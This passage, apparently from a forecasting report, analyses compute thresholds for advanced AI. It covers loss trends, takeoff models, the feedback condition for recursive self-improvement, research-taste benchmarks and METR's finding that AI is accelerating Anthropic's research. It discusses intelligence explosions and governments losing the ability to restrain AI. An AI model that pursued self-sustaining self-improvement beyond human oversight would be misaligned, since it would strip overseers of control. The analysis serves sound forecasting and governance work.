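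Recent models suggest that the bound is loose. By the same formula, readers could identify a model trained with 10^26 Chinchilla-era FLOP after about 1,000 tokens, or a page and a half. Better algorithms have since raised that to only a few pages. Yet models of this generation are solving famous open problems in mathematics. The direct approach is therefore some evidence against the highest brain-based estimates, such as 10^38 or 10^41 FLOP, but it cannot rule out a low threshold.

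### OpenAI's losses and the next window

For years the leading developers kept their losses secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of training. Pachocki said he wanted developers to have a shared measure of progress that they could also base common limits on.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

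These differences are small per token when converted back into probabilities. GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token an average probability of 37 percent (geometric mean), GPT-4 gave it 40 percent, and the model that did the mathematics gave it 47 percent. The figure would be about 50 percent in the window that Pachocki names. But the probability of a thousand-token program is the product of a thousand such probabilities, so a small gain per token makes the whole program vastly more likely.

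The forecast is based partly on the new abilities that came with earlier drops. The drop from 0.99 to 0.91 separates GPT-3.5 from GPT-4, and the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 led to models that can do research mathematics. Reaching the window from 0.76 would take a further drop of 0.06 to 0.08, about the same size as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so it is reasonable to expect new abilities again. But two earlier drops are very little to extrapolate from, and no theory explains why the important abilities should appear at 0.69 rather than at 0.74 or 0.60.

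The forecast also holds only if the loss keeps falling, and the compute required for that depends on the floor. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP. Without that chart, outsiders can only try different floors. The table assumes that loss on OpenAI's code falls with the same exponent as in the Chinchilla study.

| Assumed floor | Gain in effective compute from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 | Further gain needed to reach 0.69 |
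|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.50 | 20-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.65 | 270-fold | 700-fold |

The low floors do not fit the history well. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, effective compute would have grown almost fiftyfold in the three and a half years or so between GPT-4 and the mathematical results, even without larger training runs. A floor near 0.65 fits better, and it puts the window at about 700 times the effective compute of the model at 0.76. A different exponent for code would change all of these numbers, but even a 700-fold gap is much smaller than most of the brain-based estimates imply.

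### The acceleration of 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after a break in February 2026. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. Because there are so few models after the break, the ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

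The forecast depends heavily on which slope is used. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and reach 0.68 in about six. At the old rate, it would take 2.7 years to reach 0.70 and 3.6 years to reach 0.68.

AI may have caused the acceleration by speeding up pretraining research, since AI systems write most of the code and can run many experiments at once. If so, the new pace should last or even increase, because each better model helps build the next. The timing is some evidence against this explanation, because a model released in February 2026 relied mostly on research from 2025, when AI did a much smaller share of the work.

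Alternatively, the fast fall may reflect several years of human research taking effect at once. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Researchers presumably kept finding better ways to pretrain, and OpenAI could use them all together when it returned to large pretraining runs. The fast fall would then be a temporary catch-up, and the average since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, would be a better guide to future progress. At that rate, the window is a year and a half to two years beyond the model at 0.76.

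More computing power could produce the same pattern. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress in machine intelligence comes mainly from growing compute, and that algorithmic advances tend to accompany access to it. If OpenAI spent far more on pretraining in 2026, the steep line reflects a jump in FLOP, and the pace of progress will depend on how fast the company can obtain chips.

The break could also be an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. Ord also points out that newer models train on more code, so a test made of code may exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov tested this concern on 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured their losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models'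 training data. The three measures agreed closely, so the use of code probably matters little.

The tokenizer may also be a problem, because OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The new tokenizer usually produces fewer tokens, so an uncorrected chart would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could make the early line too flat but could not produce a sudden drop in 2026.

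Anthropic's data make it less likely that OpenAI's break is purely an artefact. In December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to Pachocki's. Techkoll reports that METR sees an apparent speed-up in the fall of Anthropic's loss in 2026 too, but a less clear one than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That favors the catch-up explanation for at least some of OpenAI's break. If AI-assisted research were the whole cause, one would expect a similarly sharp break at Anthropic, which also uses AI heavily in its research. The two companies test on different code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

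### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan values loss as a research tool, for instance to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his examples, which include o3's lead over GPT-4o. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index called AECI. The OpenAI models in the list differ even more.

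| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If loss determined ability, GPT-4.5 would be the best model in the table. But it trails o3 by 12 points, even though their gap in loss is more than ten times the gap between o3 and GPT-4o. The results do not depend on Anthropic's choice of index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* ranks the four models in the same order using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

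The ECI and the loss began improving faster at different times. The ECI rose 26 points from GPT-4 (125.8) to GPT-5.2 (152.0), while OpenAI's loss barely changed. GPT-4 was only about 7 points ahead of GPT-3.5. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a corresponding change in trend.

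In a research note of December 5, reported by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offer a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ in how well they predict text and how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning. Both abilities raise scores on benchmarks that don't limit how much a model writes. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models, so scores could rise steadily while first one and then the other improved.

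According to overfeed.news, writing out a chain of thought does not lower a model's loss, so reasoning and lower loss are separate sources of ability. This fits Pachocki's report in September that better pretraining was making OpenAI's models much smarter even when they did not reason in words. A test that allows unlimited reasoning may partly conceal this gain, since a weaker model can make up some of the difference by thinking for longer.

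Ivanov has the best estimate of how much progress happens without any change in loss. He studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He corrected their losses for differences in tokenizers and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval, 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of their progress happened at constant loss (interval, 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. For OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the share must have been much higher.

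### Whether loss predicts ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, raised a more basic objection to OpenAI's chart. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes him as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the vertical axis. Researchers could forecast that a larger run would reach a loss of 0.76, but they did not forecast that a model at that loss would solve famous problems in mathematics. If they could not predict when that ability would appear, their predictions of when the next one will appear deserve little trust.

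One reply is that loss has tracked ability well in practice. Raschka notes that loss still closely matches the performance people perceive in real use. Models of different sizes also tend to have learned similar things by the time they reach the same loss, so loss does indicate something about what a model has learned. In Ivanov's data, loss and release date together account for 90 percent of the variation in ECI. However, all of this evidence comes from existing models, and the scores Ivanov used to fit his formula cover a range in which the transition had not happened.

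Developers have predicted some skills in advance. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it used smaller models, some with a thousandth of the compute, to forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. This method requires small models to have the skill to a slight degree, so that researchers can measure how it improves with compute and extrapolate. It therefore can't forecast an ability that every smaller model lacks completely. Solving a famous open problem was such an ability until 2026, and running a long research program without human help may be another.

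Another difficulty is that equal reductions in loss do not bring equal gains in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares prediction loss in AI to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not linearly. The published figures are consistent with this. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 and the ECI rose by about 7 points. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by only 0.028 and the ECI rose by about 9. The comparison is rough, because post-training also improved between those models and the early scores are uncertain by ten points or more. But if the next 0.07 reduction brings a much larger gain in ability than the first 0.08, the forecast from past steps is too low.

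The direct approach is only a limited answer to Yudkowsky. It included an advance estimate of the loss that should be enough for human-level work, but not of where abilities would first appear, and a model can be very capable at a much higher loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could still be brilliant, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur.

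Pachocki's window is a prediction, so it could become the first good test of Yudkowsky's objection, but only if someone says beforehand which capabilities count as transformative. The phrase "further transformative capabilities" is so broad that almost any impressive result at 0.69 would seem to confirm the prediction.

Even a correct window would shift over time, because it describes what a model could do with roughly the post-training of 2026. If ability at a fixed loss keeps rising as it did among Ivanov's models, a later model could reach the same abilities at a higher loss, and so with less pretraining compute than the scaling law gives for a loss of 0.69.

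## Estimates based on AI automating AI research

Another approach defines the start of the AGI transition as the point when AI measurably speeds up its own development. Forecasters then don't have to guess which loss or brain size matters, and developers can try to measure the speed-up directly. To get a compute threshold, forecasters have to estimate how much compute it takes to train a model that can do a given share of AI research, and whether the speed-up then grows or fades.

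### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, was an early formal model of this process. Davidson assumed that AI can do a growing share of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, as effective compute rises, whereas Cotra had looked for a single amount of compute. He measured takeoff from when AI can do 20 percent of these tasks to when it can do all of them. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio of the effective compute needed for all of the tasks to the amount needed for 20 percent of them.

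His central values were 10^36 FLOP for full automation and a gap of four orders of magnitude, which puts 20 percent automation at 10^32 FLOP. Nobody can measure the gap in advance. The human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, which suggests a narrow gap, but the variety of human jobs suggests a wide one.

The tasks that AI takes over include improving algorithms and designing chips, so each rise in effective compute brings the next one sooner. In a simplified run with Davidson's central values, training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, and each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 20 percent of tasks. If AI does its share f of the research almost instantly, people have only 1 − f left to do, and algorithmic progress is 1 / (1 − f) times as fast.

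| Effective compute (FLOP) | Share of tasks automated | Speed of algorithmic progress | Time to the next tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^32 | 20% | 1.25× | 9.3 months |
| 10^33 | 40% | 1.7× | 8.0 months |
| 10^34 | 60% | 2.5× | 6.3 months |
| 10^35 | 80% | 5× | 3.9 months |
| 10^36 | 100% | – | – |

The run takes about two years and four months, compared with almost three and a half years if AI contributed nothing to research. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, it would take 16 months. Davidson's full model, which also includes diminishing returns, better chip design and rising investment, gave a median of about three years for the same stretch.

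The 10^32 figure already looks too high for AI research. A 2026 training run of 10^26 FLOP, converted to 2020 terms, is less than a thousandth of that. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Research at one AI company is a small and unusually favorable part of the economy, so 20 percent of that work is not equivalent to Davidson's 20 percent, but AI research is the part of the economy that drives the feedback. If today's models are at the 20 percent point for AI research, and full automation still takes four orders of magnitude more compute, it would take about 10^30 FLOP with 2026 algorithms.

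### The feedback condition

If training compute stopped growing at the start of the simplified run, better algorithms alone would complete it in a little over four years. But that run leaves out diminishing returns: researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. With the number of chips fixed, AI can keep up the pace only if each gain in capability adds enough research effort to do the extra work.

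Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this condition as a product of three quantities:

u × v × w > 1

Here u is the return on research, the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency that each 1 percent growth in research effort can sustain. The variable v is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and w is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

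Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set u to 1. They estimate from Epoch AI's data on existing models that w is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points and a tenfold increase adds 15. The condition then holds if v is above 1 / 6.5, or 0.154, which means that each ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

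They roughly estimate v by comparing two Claude models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so v is about 0.09 and the whole product is about 0.6.

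To see what a product of 0.6 means, suppose that a developer doubles the efficiency of its algorithms in six months. Its models gain 4.5 ECI points, which raises research effort by a factor of 1.5. But because u is 1, the next doubling takes twice the work, so it lasts eight months, and the one after that lasts almost eleven. If v were 0.20, the same 4.5 points would raise research effort by a factor of about 2.5. The next doubling would then take less than five months and the one after that four. Infinitely many doublings would take 32 months in total, though some other limit would stop them first.

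All the inputs are uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of u between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. With the highest of these, v needs to be only 0.08, so the estimate of 0.09 meets the condition. One estimate of algorithmic progress that includes post-training is tenfold a year, which would make u about 2.1. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. A twofold gain over 16 points makes v about 0.04. With defensible inputs, the product can therefore be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2.

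### A sharp threshold or a gradual slope

If the product stays below 1, AI speeds up research without starting a self-sustaining process. More training compute brings better models and somewhat faster progress, but no particular level of compute separates safe training runs from dangerous ones. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow more capability than a limit of 10^26, and setting the limit three times too high or too low would be a moderate mistake.

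If the product rises above 1, the compute needed for the first model capable enough to push it there is a real threshold. A developer with such a model could keep improving it on the chips it already had, and a limit on further training runs would come too late to stop this. Chan and colleagues model progress after full automation, when doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. They calculate that if u stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast as it is now within about a year and a half.

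One case can also follow the other, because v changes as AI improves. It was close to zero for early language models, which could hardly help with research, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still rising. A gradual slope could therefore lead up to a sharp threshold. The feedback can also weaken again, a pattern they call a growth spurt. If training has two equal costs and AI makes one of them ten times smaller, the total falls to 55 percent of what it was, and even removing that cost entirely would only halve the total. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can improve it twofold at most.

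A self-sustaining acceleration might also be confined to AI research and other work that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. The feedback requires only the narrow ones. AI could become far better at optimizing code and proving theorems while businesses saw little change. That would widen the gap between the threshold for automated AI research and the one for explosive economic growth.

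### Research taste

The estimate of 0.09 covers only part of the feedback. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI helps because each copy does more research work. More capable AI may also choose better experiments, which would produce more discoveries from the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this ability in *TasteVal*. They define research taste as skill at picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and their benchmark tests only the last two.

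TasteVal has eight research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The model then designs its next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts do the tasks under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. A model that matches the best human score in half the chip time has a compute multiplier of 2.

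Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, or every 4.6 ECI points (interval, 3.1 to 8.8). Before then, it doubled every 14 months, or every 15.7 points.

A doubling every 4.6 points is growth of 0.151 per point, which can go into the feedback condition. Let E be the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI, K the share that goes to running AI researchers, and q the benefit of one ECI point to the quality of those researchers:

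v = 0.151 × E + q × K

Cunningham and colleagues put q between 0.15 and 0.3. With q at 0.2, a fully automated laboratory that split its spending equally between experiments and AI researchers would have a v of 0.18, above the required 0.154. If human researchers, experiments and AI researchers each took a third of the spending, v would be only 0.12. Taste therefore strengthens the case for a sharp threshold, but mainly once AI has replaced most human researchers.

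The tasks are easier than real research, partly because they use one chip and give the model a quick, reliable score after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was only noise, whereas the best human experts measured the noise in their first experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments. They found no component that was new to the research literature, but the human experts' submissions had none either, so the test may give little room for invention. If further progress depends on new ideas, the recent trend is weak evidence of how long it will continue.

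### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has built a forecasting model called the AI Futures Model. In the model, AI first automates coding, then gets better at deciding which research to do, a skill called research taste, and finally surpasses people at everything. The speed of the later stages depends heavily on how fast research taste improves with effective compute. The project estimates that AI that outperforms top human experts would have an ECI of about 210.

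GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, has an ECI of 152, which is 58 points below 210. At 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, the gap is 3.9 orders of magnitude, almost the same as Davidson's effective FLOP gap. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used for GPT-5.2. If it used about 10^26 FLOP, a model with an ECI of 210 would take roughly 10^30 FLOP with the algorithms of late 2025. This estimate assumes that the relation between compute and ECI among existing models holds far beyond their range, and that future gains from post-training are no larger than past ones.

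Jaffe and Sherburn tested how their results would change the forecast, using the parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, had chosen in August 2026. With those parameters, taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. In 51 percent of simulations, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. Replacing 8 points with 4.6 raises that share to 88 percent. The median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that it arrives before 2030 rises from 46 to 69 percent.

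Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It implies that over 58 points, taste becomes about 150 times better if it doubles every 8 points, and more than 6,000 times better if it doubles every 4.6 points. TasteVal compares models whose multipliers range from 0.03 to 2.3, so it offers no evidence that such large improvements are possible. The extrapolation still shows how much the forecast depends on a parameter that until now came from expert judgment.

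### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Benchmarks can only suggest whether AI speeds up real research, so METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a company where this may already be happening. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

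METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, they improved 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration is less certain. It rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted because it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

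The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

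Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If these had contributed equally to earlier progress and only algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple for the total to double. Algorithmic progress depends on both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling it with the same experiments takes nine times as much labor. Cotra considers a range of assumptions, adjusts upward because ideas have become harder to find, and estimates a gain of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from their internal models.

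She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But under her assumption that labor and experiments matter equally, ten times the labor raises total research effort only about 3.2-fold. AECI has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, so even if the whole gain came within one year, research effort would grow by only 4 percent per point, far below the 15 percent that Cunningham and colleagues calculate for the feedback condition. The latest models may well add more per point, but the pace of progress could double without a self-sustaining loop, because chips, spending and staff are all growing too.

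Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines the loop step by step. He now thinks each gain in capability adds much more research labor than he had believed. His view of how much that labor adds to total research effort has changed only slightly, because compute could still become a bottleneck. His view of how much progress the total effort brings has changed a little more. He considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI research accelerates until it produces superintelligence, more likely than before but far from inevitable.

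If METR is right about the cause, AI is already measurably speeding up its own development, and the transition has begun by this approach's definition. According to backslashN's LessWrong thread, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the threshold for the start of the transition would be around 10^26 FLOP or lower with current algorithms, while the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration could still be several orders of magnitude higher.

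### Other explanations for the speed-up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation. The best ECI scores began rising twice as fast in 2024 because of OpenAI's reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup until late 2025, when their scores also began rising twice as fast. If AI had accelerated research on top of the gain from reasoning models, the leading scores should now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's pace has doubled once. Anthropic's doubling could be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI got a year earlier.

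Several facts fit this explanation. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to AI doing the research, because AI agents were not good enough then. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. Its estimate also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers, as one would expect if Anthropic were partly catching up. METR suggests the estimate could also have dropped because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

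A larger model could also account for some of the rise. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new family of models above its Opus series. Mowshowitz writes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once at Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate. The unreleased models that METR included rule that out, because they continue on the steeper line. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well, which would mean a smaller acceleration.

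The rest of the disagreement concerns compute. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection is about the remaining compute, which is used for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times as much labor makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and so does a 3.5-fold increase in both labor and experimental compute. An observer who knows only the rate of progress therefore cannot tell which of these increases caused it.

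The next year of scores should help decide between these explanations. OpenAI's trend was roughly straight after its break in 2024. If Anthropic's acceleration came from reinforcement learning, its scores should also rise in a straight line, at about 29 points a year. If AI is speeding up AI research enough, their growth should accelerate again without a matching increase in chips.

### Scarce chips

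Many who doubt that AI research can accelerate by itself point to its need for experiments. An idea for a better training method is worth little until someone tests it, and tests require chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. Even if OpenAI had given up those final runs, it could have run only about 11 percent more experiments.

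AI will make labor plentiful long before it makes chips plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. How much those researchers could achieve depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to thinking and coding and half to waiting for results. If AI did the thinking and coding instantly, research would go only twice as fast, however many AI researchers the company had. The economists Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labor can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

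The problem is worse if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. A trick that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need bigger tests as the largest models grow. Chan and colleagues write that, in that case, the limited data suggest software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Some algorithms may also bring large benefits only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as training compute keeps up. A limit on training compute would then eventually stop capability from rising, however clever the automated researchers were. Training runs also currently take three months or more, and extra researchers cannot do much to shorten them.

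Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long studied the economics of AI, expects a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. There is some historical reason for caution, since companies in fields from agriculture to semiconductors have kept progress steady only by increasing their research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Erdil and others finding the same for software and AI, before AI itself began to contribute.

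Anthropic's evidence is evidence against the strictest version of this argument. Davidson reasons that if extra labor were almost useless without faster growth in compute, progress could not have doubled while training compute kept growing at its old rate. This evidence is weaker if Tadepalli is right that experimental compute rose at the same time. It also doesn't rule out the view Davidson finds more plausible, that scarce compute stops the acceleration only when progress is several times as fast as today. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

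Researchers can also get more out of the same chips. They already predict the results of large runs from small ones, and better extrapolation methods would save more compute. TasteVal's multiplier measures another saving, since an AI with twice an expert's taste needs half the chip time for the same result. The world's stock of AI chips is also currently growing about 3.3-fold a year, and revenue from better AI helps to pay for them. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Scarce chips may therefore slow the feedback much more under a treaty that caps them than they do in the current market.

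### Whether capability has a scale

Almost every number in this approach depends on the ECI, which Epoch AI calculates by giving each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. It chooses the values that best fit all the benchmark scores. A model does well on benchmarks whose difficulty is below its ability and badly on those above it. This ranks models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. But the size of a point is a convention, which Epoch AI set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

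The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that no vertical axis for capability is the right one. Nobody has shown that the step from 130 to 140 on the capability index is as large as the step from 150 to 160, whereas temperature in kelvin is proportional to something physical. Stretching the upper part of the index could turn a straight trend into an accelerating one while leaving every model in the same order. If this is right, the claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled depends partly on how the index is scaled. The figure of 210 is also hard to interpret, because no existing model or person has a score near it.

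TasteVal contains a clear example of the problem. Progress became almost five times as fast in December 2025 when measured by the chip time a model needs to match an expert. But the same runs show a steady doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, when measured by the quality of the model's final result. Both measures are reasonable, and neither is more fundamental.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the feedback condition. If Epoch AI made each point half as large, a point would add about half as much research effort, but a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would bring twice as many points, so the product u × v × w would not change. ECI is only an intermediate step between research effort and algorithmic efficiency, which have their own units. This works only if researchers estimate v and w over the same range of models, which they have not really done. The 9 percent comes from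 recent Claude models, while the 6.5 comes from a regression across many models.

Models with the same score can also have different strengths. One may write excellent code but choose experiments poorly, while another does the reverse, and only one of them may be able to accelerate research. GPT-4.5 and o3 show that pretraining loss can be a poor guide to benchmark scores, and benchmark scores may be just as poor a guide to usefulness in a laboratory. A forecaster could avoid the index by defining the threshold directly, for example as the least training compute that produces a model able to double the pace of research with the number of chips held fixed. However, a developer could confirm that a model had reached this threshold only by using it for research and measuring the pace.

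## Why the threshold falls over time

A threshold in FLOP is correct only for the algorithms of a particular year, because developers keep improving the network's design, the training procedure and the training data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

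### Effective compute

Suppose that an ability takes C₀ FLOP in a base year t₀, and that the compute needed for it falls by a factor of g each year. In year t it takes

C = C₀ / g^(t − t₀)

The effective compute E of a run of C FLOP in year t is therefore

E = C × g^(t − t₀)

With training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

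The formula simplifies by using one multiplier for all training runs. This is accurate only if an improvement that halves the compute needed for a small run also halves the compute needed for a large one. Much of the disagreement over the rate of progress comes from cases where it does not.

### The baseline of threefold a year

To measure the rate, researchers compare models from different years and ask how much less compute the newer ones needed for the same result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on standard test texts. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and let both its parameters N and its training tokens D become more effective over time:

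N_eff = N × e^(n × (t − t₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d × (t − t₀))

Here n and d are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D in the scaling law with N_eff and D_eff, then chose the n and d that best matched the recorded losses. Compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate n + d. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12 months, compute efficiency would double every 8 months.

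They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval, 4.5 to 14.3), a 2.7-fold fall each year, which forecasters usually round to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two similar estimates. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, and a study of the falling prices of open-weight models implies about threefold.

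From 2014 to 2023, the trend compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything like the compute of 2023. The total is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues warn against using it to predict that very small models will one day match very large ones.

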